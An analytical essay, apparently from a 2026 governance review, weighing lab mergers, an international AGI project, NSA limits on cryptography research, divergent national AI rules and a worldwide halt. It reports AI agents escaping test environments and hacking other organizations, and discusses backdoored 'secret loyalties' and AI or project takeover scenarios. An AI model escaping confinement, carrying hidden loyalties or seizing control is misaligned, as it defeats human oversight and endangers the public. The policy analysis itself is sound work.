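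If leaders justify a merger as the way to beat China, they may also find it politically hard to pause later, even with a comfortable lead.

### One target or three

Merging labs might improve security. In Scher's example, three projects that each have a 33% risk of theft are worse than one with a 50% risk, because hackers have a 70% chance of stealing from at least one of the three.

This calculation assumes that the three thefts are independent. If all three labs use the same vulnerable software, for instance, hackers are more likely to steal from all of them or none. With a correlation of 0.5, the earlier model of shared outcomes gives a 52% chance of at least one theft. If the correlation is above about 0.55, three projects are safer than one.

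The example also assumes that when the hackers split their effort equally among three labs, their chance against each falls only from 50% to 33%. This would make sense if they soon ran out of good ideas against any one target. But if they were equally likely to find a way in during every hour of work, a third of the effort would give them a 21% chance against each lab and a 50% chance of at least one theft, the same as for the central project.

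Both versions assume that hackers would put in the same total effort either way, but a single project would be a more valuable target and might attract more. If the extra effort raised its risk of theft above 70%, Scher's three labs would be safer. A very large project could also have more to protect than the labs it replaced. For example, one project with 5,000 employees has more potential spies than three labs with 1,000 each.

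Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would make models harder for anyone to steal, partly because the government would help protect the project, but would also give China a stronger motive to steal them. They therefore expect a merger to reduce the risk from less capable thieves more than the risk from China.

### Secret loyalties and coups

The strongest argument for keeping several labs is that a single project would make it easier for people to abuse AI. It would have more resources than any single competitor, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose misconduct. It would not need to sell its best systems to keep up with rivals, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centers of power.

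One danger is a secret loyalty, Hadshar and Davidson's term for an undetected bias in an AI system toward its developers or some other small group. Such a system might give advice that subtly favors the group, or contain a backdoor that lets the group control it. If officials, soldiers and companies all relied on the system, the group could use it to seize power. A permanent dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died in the coup.

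Outside experts make a secret loyalty harder to hide. Suppose each outside team has a 30% chance of finding one. Together, three independent teams would find it 66% of the time, and five would find it 83% of the time. If the teams used similar tests and their failures had a correlation of 0.5, five teams would find it only 57% of the time.

Rival labs are not ideal inspectors because they can usually test only the products a competitor sells, whereas an official auditor could examine the model itself and its training data. Hadshar and Davidson also note that fierce competition gives a chief executive an excuse to skip internal checks, which could make a secret loyalty easier to install.

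A single project could have formal limits on its power, such as requirements to sell access through many companies, publish its risk analyses, and stay out of advertising, media investments and political lobbying. But the government or the project could abandon these policies, and Hadshar and Davidson ask what would make a project obey them once it had become enormously powerful. A lab with competitors, by contrast, has to keep offering its customers good systems even if its leaders would prefer not to.

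Having several labs does not guarantee a balance of power either. They could collude, or one could use AI to speed up its own research and leave the others far behind. To prevent this, Hadshar and Davidson suggest outside oversight and cheap public access to models nearly as good as the leader's best. The leader could also be required to sell rivals the weights of any model it trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. But these sales would weaken security, because each would create another copy that hackers could steal.

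### Takeover by AI or by people

The best argument for a single project is that it could develop AI in controlled steps. In the discussion of the Forethought post, Scher proposed inspecting each new system carefully, using the safe ones for alignment research, and not building the next until developers were confident it would be safe. A lone project could pause between steps without a domestic rival overtaking it, and a government could stop one project more easily than several. A single project would also make fewer attempts that could go wrong, as in Scher's urn argument. Several labs could work this way only if they all agreed to or a regulator forced them to.

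Hadshar and Davidson say it is very unclear whether centralization would be good or bad, but tentatively judge it bad because it concentrates power. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many other researchers do, and say they have not modeled how this risk compares with the risk of a dictatorship.

A rough calculation shows how much that estimate matters. Suppose that a merger cuts the risk of AI takeover by 40% but raises the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 8%, and that the two risks are independent.

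| Risk of AI takeover with several labs | Total risk with several labs | Total risk with one project |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 11% |
| 14% | 16% | 16% |
| 20% | 22% | 19% |
| 30% | 31% | 25% |

On these invented numbers, a merger is worthwhile only if the risk of AI takeover is above 14%. So people who agree about the effects of a merger can still disagree about whether to have one, because they estimate that risk differently. But Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a merger would reduce the risk of takeover much, because they expect China to speed up. If a merger did not reduce that risk at all, the single project would be worse in every row.

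They list several ways they could be wrong. Regulators might fail to slow a race between several labs, or only a central project might be able to keep its models secure. Someone might also design reliable checks on a central project, though they had not seen any that convinced them.

They think how well the projects are governed matters more than how many there are. One accountable project could be better than several badly regulated labs, and several well-regulated labs could be better than an unaccountable monopoly. But good governance in either case depends on a competent US government. A government that cannot regulate five labs may not be able to run one safely, so both plans could fail because of the same incompetence.

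Davidson later preferred two projects to one or six, which is a sensible compromise if the main danger is that one group controls everything. A second project is a competitor that can examine the first's systems and resist a coup. A sixth adds much less of this protection but still adds another chance of an accident or theft. Davidson also doubted that a typical government project would be much better than companies at holding back misaligned models, though a well-designed one under responsible leaders could be.

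Hadshar and Davidson argue that high training costs lead to fewer projects, but not necessarily to only one. They are replying to people who think the rising cost of training makes a merger inevitable. For example, if training AGI costs $100 billion and the market for it is worth $250 billion, two companies can split the market and both make a profit. Governments can also get the military benefits of AI by hiring private companies, as they do for other weapons and equipment.

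### An international project

Sharing control among countries might keep the advantages of a single project while making a dictatorship less likely. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a detailed version of this idea called "Intelsat for AGI", after the organization countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.

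The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations unless the project approved. Countries outside the project that followed the same limit would receive a share of the profits and access to some models, while those that broke it would lose all AI-related trade.

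The project would hire one or more companies to build the AI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as otherwise. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner in return for a lead big enough to let the project slow down when it mattered most.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or setting the values it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members. To make it harder for the United States to take over, half of the computing power would be in other member countries, every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centers, and each would hold part of the encrypted model weights. Unlocking the weights would take two-thirds of the founding members.

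The voting rules have a possible loophole. The other founders would hold 15% of the shares, the project would reserve 10% for countries that follow its limits, and new members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could also buy these shares, but without votes. If companies bought all 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 percentage points that could still carry votes, or 67.5%, slightly more than two-thirds. The only remaining check on American control of major decisions would be the requirement that founding members consent, which the draft treaty omits.

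Forethought tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, while Hadshar and Davidson lean toward several labs. They differ partly over what would happen without an international project. Such a project limits any single country's power compared with a purely American one, but it concentrates power and could stifle innovation compared with well-regulated companies. The proposal's author has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to lead to alignment being solved.

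The proposal would prevent any single country from controlling AGI, but it does not require the project to try more than one technical approach. The nine governments could all approve a model with a hidden flaw.

### Several teams inside one project

A single project could still test several safety methods before committing to one. It may even do this better than separate labs, because its managers can see all the results and prevent anyone from deploying a worse system.

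But teams with the same employer can easily become alike. Their managers may favor one approach, move its critics to other work and cancel the alternatives when money is short. Something similar may have happened in nuclear fusion research. One commenter on Hadshar and Davidson's post argued that supporters of a single reactor design, the tokamak, won most of the government funding for about half a century and crowded out other designs. Another commenter thought that progress had instead depended on better magnets and materials.

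To keep variety, a project could guarantee each safety team its own budget and computing power for several years, and have some teams train models from scratch on different data. An international project could hire two or three companies with different methods. These measures would cost money and slow the project, so managers in a hurry would be tempted to drop them.

Independent auditors could look for both accidents and abuse. They would need full access to the models, and someone other than the project should pay them. If they could report only to the project's director, they would offer little protection against a director who wanted to build a secret loyalty into the models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a board set limits on what AI systems may do when they help with research, and that oversight increase as the systems speed up the work. A board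 can restrain managers, but it can't replace outside auditors, because its members share responsibility for the project's success.

### The dispute over cryptography research

In late 2026, the US government tried to consolidate one small part of AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics to resist quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses.

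The NSA had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report described in Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026). Google paused too, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at any important findings. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and VandeHei found it unclear whether every lab had paused.

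The government's reasons resemble the security argument for a merger. VandeHei reports that the labs had not broken the encryption but believed they might with enough computing power, and that intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. A small team has fewer people who could leak it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the government should decide how companies do this research and who sees the results.

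The companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security, and begun adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, but their joint statement did not announce a pause. They argued that testing gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

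A day earlier, Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, had welcomed closer coordination with security agencies, but distinguished careful disclosure from slowing discovery. People trust a code after many independent attempts to break it have failed, and Goldwasser doubted that anyone could confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few labs. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though the argument does not depend on this.

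Two labs found weaknesses separately, which supports Goldwasser, although their statement does not say whether they found the same ones. If two teams can make such discoveries within months of each other, a third probably can too. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, so a three-month lead could run out before they are done. The lead in code-breaking may be longer, because code-breaking could take a great deal of computing power, and China has less of it.

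Giving one agency the first look also concentrates power. The NSA both breaks foreign codes and advises Americans on protecting theirs, so it could be tempted to keep a useful weakness secret instead of warning people to fix it. Having researchers at several labs would make such a secret harder to keep. They could keep searching separately under the same strict rules about who may see the results, which would limit theft without leaving all the work to one team.

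But no American arrangement would bind researchers elsewhere. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans could not. Some foreign cryptographers at American labs could also lose access to their own discoveries if the government classified them.

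## Different rules in different countries

American restrictions on cryptography research apply only in the United States, and most other AI rules also apply only in the country that made them. Governments could agree on one rule for everyone, or they could keep their differences as insurance, because a mistake in one country's rules would not bind the rest of the world.

### The rules in December 2026

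The European Union's AI Act legally requires AI developers to be transparent and to reduce risks. Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to investigate suspected violations and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. An early test of these powers concerns incidents from last summer, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organizations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. So far the Commission has only sent the companies questions and is still assessing their answers. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on December 6 that formal proceedings could open in December or January.

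The Act may not cover these incidents because it exempts research, and both companies were testing their models when the agents escaped. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already disputing the law's scope when the inquiry became public in October. Stanciuc cites people familiar with the matter who think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

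The United States relies mainly on promises at the federal level. President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: companies should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

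The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies have now agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce plans for technical controls by December 31. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

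Some American states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. Several proposals in Congress would replace such laws with a national standard:

- A House draft from June would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
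- The FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced in July, would set uniform rules on audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives avoiding a patchwork of state rules as one of its aims.
- A Senate draft from September would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.

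None of these is law yet. Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork to survive the election but thinks it could lead to a federal standard and closer ties with Europe.

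China regulates AI mainly when companies offer it to the public. Under its Interim Measures of 2023, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. Since September 2025, they have also had to label AI-generated content. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for closer monitoring of AI risks. The Interim Measures do not apply to systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

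The European and Chinese rules have very different purposes, but both may miss a dangerous model that escapes before release. If so, two regimes that seem independent would fail for the same reason. The American accord does cover training, but nobody can enforce it.

There are also fewer separate experiments than laws, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all subject to the accord, California's law and the AI Act, often for the same model. If their safety record improves in 2027, it will be hard to tell which rule caused the improvement. The clearest contrast is between American and Chinese developers, but they also differ in chips, money and distance from the frontier.

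### Two rules, one of them dangerous

Suppose governments are choosing between two rules for developing advanced AI. A program has a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe under one rule and a 30% risk under the other, but nobody knows which is which. If the world runs a single program under a rule picked at random, the risk is 17.5%.

Suppose two governance regimes each run one program, under different rules. If harm crosses borders, the world survives only if both programs succeed, so the risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.70 = 33.5%. If harm stays within the regime that caused it and each regime covers half the world, the average loss is 17.5% of the world, as before, but the chance of losing everything is 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5%.

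| Arrangement | Harm crosses borders: risk of total loss | Harm stays inside: average share lost | Harm stays inside: risk of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One world program, random rule | 17.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Two programs, same random rule | 30.4% | 17.5% | 4.6% |
| Two programs, different rules | 33.5% | 17.5% | 1.5% |
| Two programs, both with the safer rule | 9.75% | 5% | 0.25% |
| One world program, safer rule | 5% | 5% | 5% |

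If harm crosses borders, going from one world program to two programs with different rules adds 16 percentage points of risk. About 13 of those points come from adding a second program, and only three from giving it a different rule. Critics of regulatory patchworks may therefore blame differences in rules for a risk that comes mostly from the number of programs.

Learning which rule is safer makes a much bigger difference. If both regimes find out in time and adopt it, the risk drops from 33.5% to 9.75%. If they also combine their programs, it drops to 5%.

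### Borders, migration and time

Some harms stay mostly inside a country. If a government lets companies use AI carelessly in its hospitals or courts, its own citizens suffer most. But an engineered virus or an AI system that copies itself across the internet would spread to other countries. A dictatorship that rules through AI falls in between, because it might stay within its own territory until it was strong enough to conquer its neighbors.

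Nobody knows for certain whether the harm from advanced AI would cross borders. If the chance that it would is *c*, two regimes that never learn from each other lose an average of 17.5% + 16%*c* of the world, so they can equal the single world program on this measure but never beat it. Someone who mainly wants to avoid losing everything would still prefer two regimes as long as *c* is below 50%. Last summer's incidents suggest that escapes do not stay local. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the breaches affected any organizations in the EU, although American companies were running the tests.

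Developers can also move to the country with the laxest rules. Suppose the program under the stricter rule moves, so that both programs follow the laxer one, and harm crosses borders. The risk is then 51% if the laxer rule is the dangerous one and 9.75% if it is the safer one. The move raises the average risk if there is more than a 58% chance that the laxer rule is the dangerous one. A chance that high is a reasonable default assumption, but a strict rule can also be the dangerous one, for instance if it forces every lab to use the same flawed safety method.

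A company that moves abroad must still comply with the AI Act if it wants to sell its models in the EU. A large market can export its rules in this way, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford has called the Brussels effect. This makes moving less attractive, but it also reduces variety, so a mistake in EU rules could spread worldwide. A company can still do its riskiest research outside the EU and keep the resulting model off the European market.

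Variety is most useful when governments learn from each other before anyone takes an irreversible step. If harm crosses borders, two regimes are safer than a single world rule chosen at random only if they have at least a 67% chance of finding the safer rule and switching to it in time. If they would then combine their programs, 56% is enough. But a world program could also test both rules itself. If it had a 20% chance of learning which is safer in time, two separate regimes would need a 78% chance to be the safer option.

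These chances may be hard to reach because governments cannot count existential catastrophes and would have to judge each rule by smaller, contained incidents. Suppose a program averages one serious incident a year under the safer rule and three under the dangerous one, and that incidents occur at random. After a year, the dangerous rule will have produced more incidents 78% of the time, the same number 13% of the time, and fewer 9% of the time. If both governments adopt the rule with fewer incidents and toss a coin after a tie, they will choose the safer rule about 84% of the time.

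The total risk is then about 16%, barely below the 17.5% of the random world rule, because a wrong choice puts both programs under the dangerous rule. The 16% excludes any risk of catastrophe during the trial year. The incident counts could also be misleading. A country that requires companies to report incidents will probably record more of them than one that doesn't, so the safer rule might look worse.

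Results from the current regimes may also come slowly. The American auditors have no deadline, and the Commission has not yet opened its first formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments could learn something from each other in 2027, but at the present pace of progress, labs will have trained several more generations of models by then.

### A worldwide halt

The most direct argument for one global rule is that a dangerous AI project anywhere could ruin everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a worldwide halt to work toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, potentially for decades.

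They argue that a smaller agreement would only buy time. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two countries would therefore lead a coalition that tried to recruit nearly every other state by offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and by threatening sanctions.

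The agreement would control training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |

The proposed halt would cap training at 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Under Forethought's plan for an international AGI project, countries would need approval only above 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times that cap. The limits differ because Forethought's project would build AGI, while the halt is meant to stop developers before they reach AGI capable of automating AI research.

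Inspectors would also track chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If each chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Someone could therefore hide a small training run much more easily than a large one.

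Better algorithms could let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations, so the agreement would also ban some AI research and use interviews, whistleblowers and other methods to verify compliance. Research is harder to police than chips, and banning some of it gives the authorities more power over what scientists may study. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think the current course creates more. They also accept that the plan would mean giving up useful AI and the United States' lead, and would risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

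Their case for a halt rests on the view that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align superintelligence, rather than on choosing the better of two existing rules. If the two rules in the earlier example left risks of 60% and 90%, even always choosing the safer one would leave a 60% risk. A halt would give researchers time to find a third option. If both rules were already fairly safe, a halt would help less and its drawbacks would matter more.

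The halt also has to be in the interest of the countries that could break it. *Against racing to AGI* describes the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country scores 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

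But racing also endangers the country that does it, through accidents, misuse or a preventive war by a rival that fears domination. Suppose this danger takes 1.5 points from any country that races. Racing alone then scores 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Racing when the rival also races scores 0.5, still more than the 0 from holding back alone. Each country now does best by matching the other, so an agreement can last if each is confident that the other is keeping to it. That confidence requires inspections. The potential benefit is large. In Gan's model of three racing labs, a common rule on pace cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than 90%.

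### Limits on capability

Labs could also agree on limits among themselves before governments sign a treaty. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that labs set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them over time. A lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

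OpenAI suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely possibilities. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

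Kaplan also worried that the measure would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text. A lab could then stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. The proposed halt's limits on training operations have a similar weakness.

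A flaw in a shared test affects every lab that uses it. If each lab chose its own test, one might notice a danger that the others missed, but each would also be tempted to choose a test that its own models passed. A compromise is to share several different tests and require a lab to stop when its model reaches the limit on any of them. This would sometimes stop a safe model, but that is a modest drawback if failing to stop a dangerous one could be irreversible.

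An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would leave out most of the world's developers. It would work best as a trial for a wider rule, because the two companies could test whether the measurements are practical before governments try to enforce them. But competition authorities might object to rivals agreeing to hold back products, so even a voluntary limit may need a government's permission.

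### A world with no outside

A world authority could choose the wrong rule, and no country would be left to show that another rule works better. The rule could be too cautious as well as too lax. A halt that never ended could cause permanent stagnation, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe. Under a worldwide halt, the officials who decided when it was safe enough to resume AI development would also control much of the research that could prove them wrong.

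A world authority could also become a tyranny. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why totalitarian governments have not lasted. One reason is succession, since the Soviet Union and China both became less totalitarian after Stalin and Mao died. Another is that freer and richer countries gave citizens and even leaders a reason to doubt the system. East Germans, for example, could watch West German television.

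A totalitarian world government would have no such neighbors, so nobody could escape from it, compare it with anything else, or be liberated by a foreign army. Caplan adds that new technology could weaken the other threats to its survival, for instance by improving surveillance or extending a dictator's life. Advanced AI could protect such a government further, because an AI system loyal to the ruler would not refuse orders the way soldiers and police sometimes do.

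Caplan guesses that a totalitarian world government has a 5% chance of emerging within the next thousand years and lasting for at least a thousand. He puts the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and at 25% if it falls to one.

These numbers are only guesses, but we can compare them with the two-rule example. If harm crosses borders and nobody learns in time, one world program has a 17.5% risk of catastrophe and two regimes have a 33.5% risk. The world program loses this advantage if it also brings more than about a 19% chance of permanent tyranny. Caplan's 25% for a full world government is higher. But a treaty on training runs would leave countries with their own armies, courts and elections, so its risk of tyranny should be much lower.

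A world government could also emerge without a treaty. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first AGI project might become one. The project's governing board would probably decide what the AGI was aligned to, and so control the AI systems that followed. If those systems improved very quickly, the project might automate almost all of the economy, build an army, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. Nobody could then force the project to give power back, though it could choose to.

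How likely one AI project is to end up ruling the world depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how far the project can go without outside help. Forethought considers a private company less likely than a government to do so, because the company's own government could seize it first. Other countries might restrain a government project by threatening war or cutting off supplies for making chips.

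If one project could pull this far ahead, letting countries keep different rules would not preserve variety for long. Several sets of rules might exist during the race, but the winner's would apply everywhere afterward. This would be worse than an agreed world rule in one respect, because the losing countries would have had no part in writing the rules they had to follow.

Forethought tentatively suggests that several democratic governments should run any project that might become a world government, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. It also suggests giving countries outside the project large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, because they might otherwise steal the model, cut corners on safety or attack the project. Finally, it suggests that the arrangement should expire after a set number of years, since people will be better able to design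 a permanent one with help from advanced AI.

Even the voting rules could matter a great deal. If each person had one vote, a country could take control by creating large numbers of digital citizens. If each country had one vote, about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought suggests preventing a takeover through digital citizens by giving each country a fixed share of the votes, but those shares could also become unfair if some populations grew much faster than others.

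The proposal to include only democracies conflicts with the worldwide halt, which would make China one of its two leading members. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join an AGI project, only 31% did. The difference is a reason not to give every country a say in a project that might rule the world. It is a weaker reason to exclude China from a halt, because a halt without China would soon fail and the halt is meant to prevent anyone from acquiring that much power.

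An expiry date on a project's authority protects its members only if they can enforce it. A project that could disarm its members could also ignore that date. The members would therefore have to keep some means of stopping it, such as control over the data centers or chip supplies, until they agreed on a permanent arrangement.

### Slow institutions and forum shopping

A well-meaning world authority could also work badly. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements. They found that a central body has more political power and is more efficient. It also helps small countries, which cannot afford to send experts to many separate negotiations.

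But large international bodies are often slow to act and hard to reform. They also struggle to make rules strict enough to work without deterring countries from joining. A strict AI treaty might attract only the countries that were already careful, while one weak enough for every country to join might not stop dangerous training runs. The proposed halt is meant to avoid this problem by putting two powerful countries in charge and having them pressure the others.

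When there are several institutions, countries can take an issue to whichever one suits them, which is called forum shopping. A government could do this to avoid strict rules, but forum shopping can also get around a deadlock. For example, when talks under a UN weapons convention failed to produce a ban on landmines, supporters of a ban negotiated their own treaty in 1997. If a single authority had exclusive powers over AI, countries could not get around a deadlock there in the same way.

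Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body covering related issues could help, but locking in an inadequate one might be worse than fragmentation. They recommended watching whether existing institutions could coordinate on their own. That advice was reasonable in 2020, when there was more time to watch. A government that expects AGI within a few years might reasonably accept a flawed treaty now, as long as it could amend the treaty later.

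### Prudent banks that fail together

Even without a world authority, national rules can become alike because each government copies what seems prudent. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) showed a comparable effect among banks, where diversifying in similar ways makes each bank safer but may make several more likely to fail at once.

Suppose there are two banks and two kinds of asset. In a given year, each kind has an 8% chance of losing 30% of its value and a 2% chance of losing 50%, independently of the other. A bank fails if its assets lose more than 20% of their value. If each bank holds a different kind, each has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1%.

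Now suppose both banks split their money evenly between the two assets. A 30% fall in one asset costs each bank only 15%, so both survive. They fail if either asset falls by 50% or both fall by 30%, and the combined probability of these outcomes is 4.6%. Each bank is now less than half as likely to fail, but because they hold the same assets, they always fail together.

| | Each bank holds one asset | Both banks hold both assets |
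|---|---|---|
| A given bank fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| At least one bank fails | 19% | 4.6% |
| Both banks fail | 1% | 4.6% |

In this example, the similar portfolios are worse only if a double failure does more than five times as much damage as a single one. Beale and colleagues were concerned about such cases, where an economy can absorb one failed bank but not many at once. They suggest that regulators could reward banks for diversifying differently from one another.

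Governments could make the same mistake with AI. Each might require its labs to combine the most popular safety methods, follow the same international standards and use the same few auditors. Every country would be safer by its own calculations, but one flaw in this shared approach could leave them all unprotected. The accord could have this effect within the United States, because the six companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards and best practices.

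The comparison supports variety only if other countries can contain or repair the damage from a failure. In a weakest-link case, where any one failure decides the outcome, the shared package would be better because it lowers the chance that at least one program fails. In the bank example, that chance falls from 19% to 4.6% when both banks hold the same mixture.

### A common minimum with variety above it

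Countries could adopt a common minimum for the most dangerous steps and choose their own rules for everything else. In the two-rule example, suppose a shared minimum lowers the risk under the dangerous rule from 30% to 10% and leaves the safer rule at 5%. If harm crosses borders, the total risk from the two regimes falls from 33.5% to 14.5%.

The minimum would also lower the risk from one world program, to 7.5%. One program would still be safer than two regimes, but the gap would shrink from 16 percentage points to seven. A world program would then be the worse choice if it brought more than about an 8% chance of permanent tyranny, compared with 19% without the minimum. A good common minimum therefore makes it less risky for countries to remain independent.

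The minimum should cover harms that cross borders and steps that nobody can reverse. It could limit the largest training runs and require every lab to protect its model weights from theft and show that it can shut its systems down. It should also apply to unreleased models, which the European and Chinese rules may not fully cover. It should require labs everywhere to report serious incidents in the same way, since governments cannot otherwise compare the results of their different rules.

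Above the minimum, countries could try different approaches to liability, auditing, public ownership and the release of weaker models. They could also fund different safety methods. If one proved safer, other countries could adopt it, though the shared limits would have to leave enough time for that.

Such a minimum would need some central enforcement, which could grow into the kind of authority its supporters wanted to avoid. Members can reduce this danger by limiting inspectors to a short list of activities, letting several countries verify compliance independently, and requiring a new vote to keep the agreement in force. The proposed worldwide halt includes independent checks by the United States and China, so neither would have to trust an international agency completely.

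The debate in Congress raises the same issue on a smaller scale. A federal minimum would let California and New York keep stricter rules and test whether they work. A federal law that overrides state rules would prevent this, but would spare companies from following many different laws. The House draft's three-year limit on the override is a partial compromise, since states could regulate again unless Congress renewed it. But three years may be too long to wait if the federal rule turns out to be dangerous.
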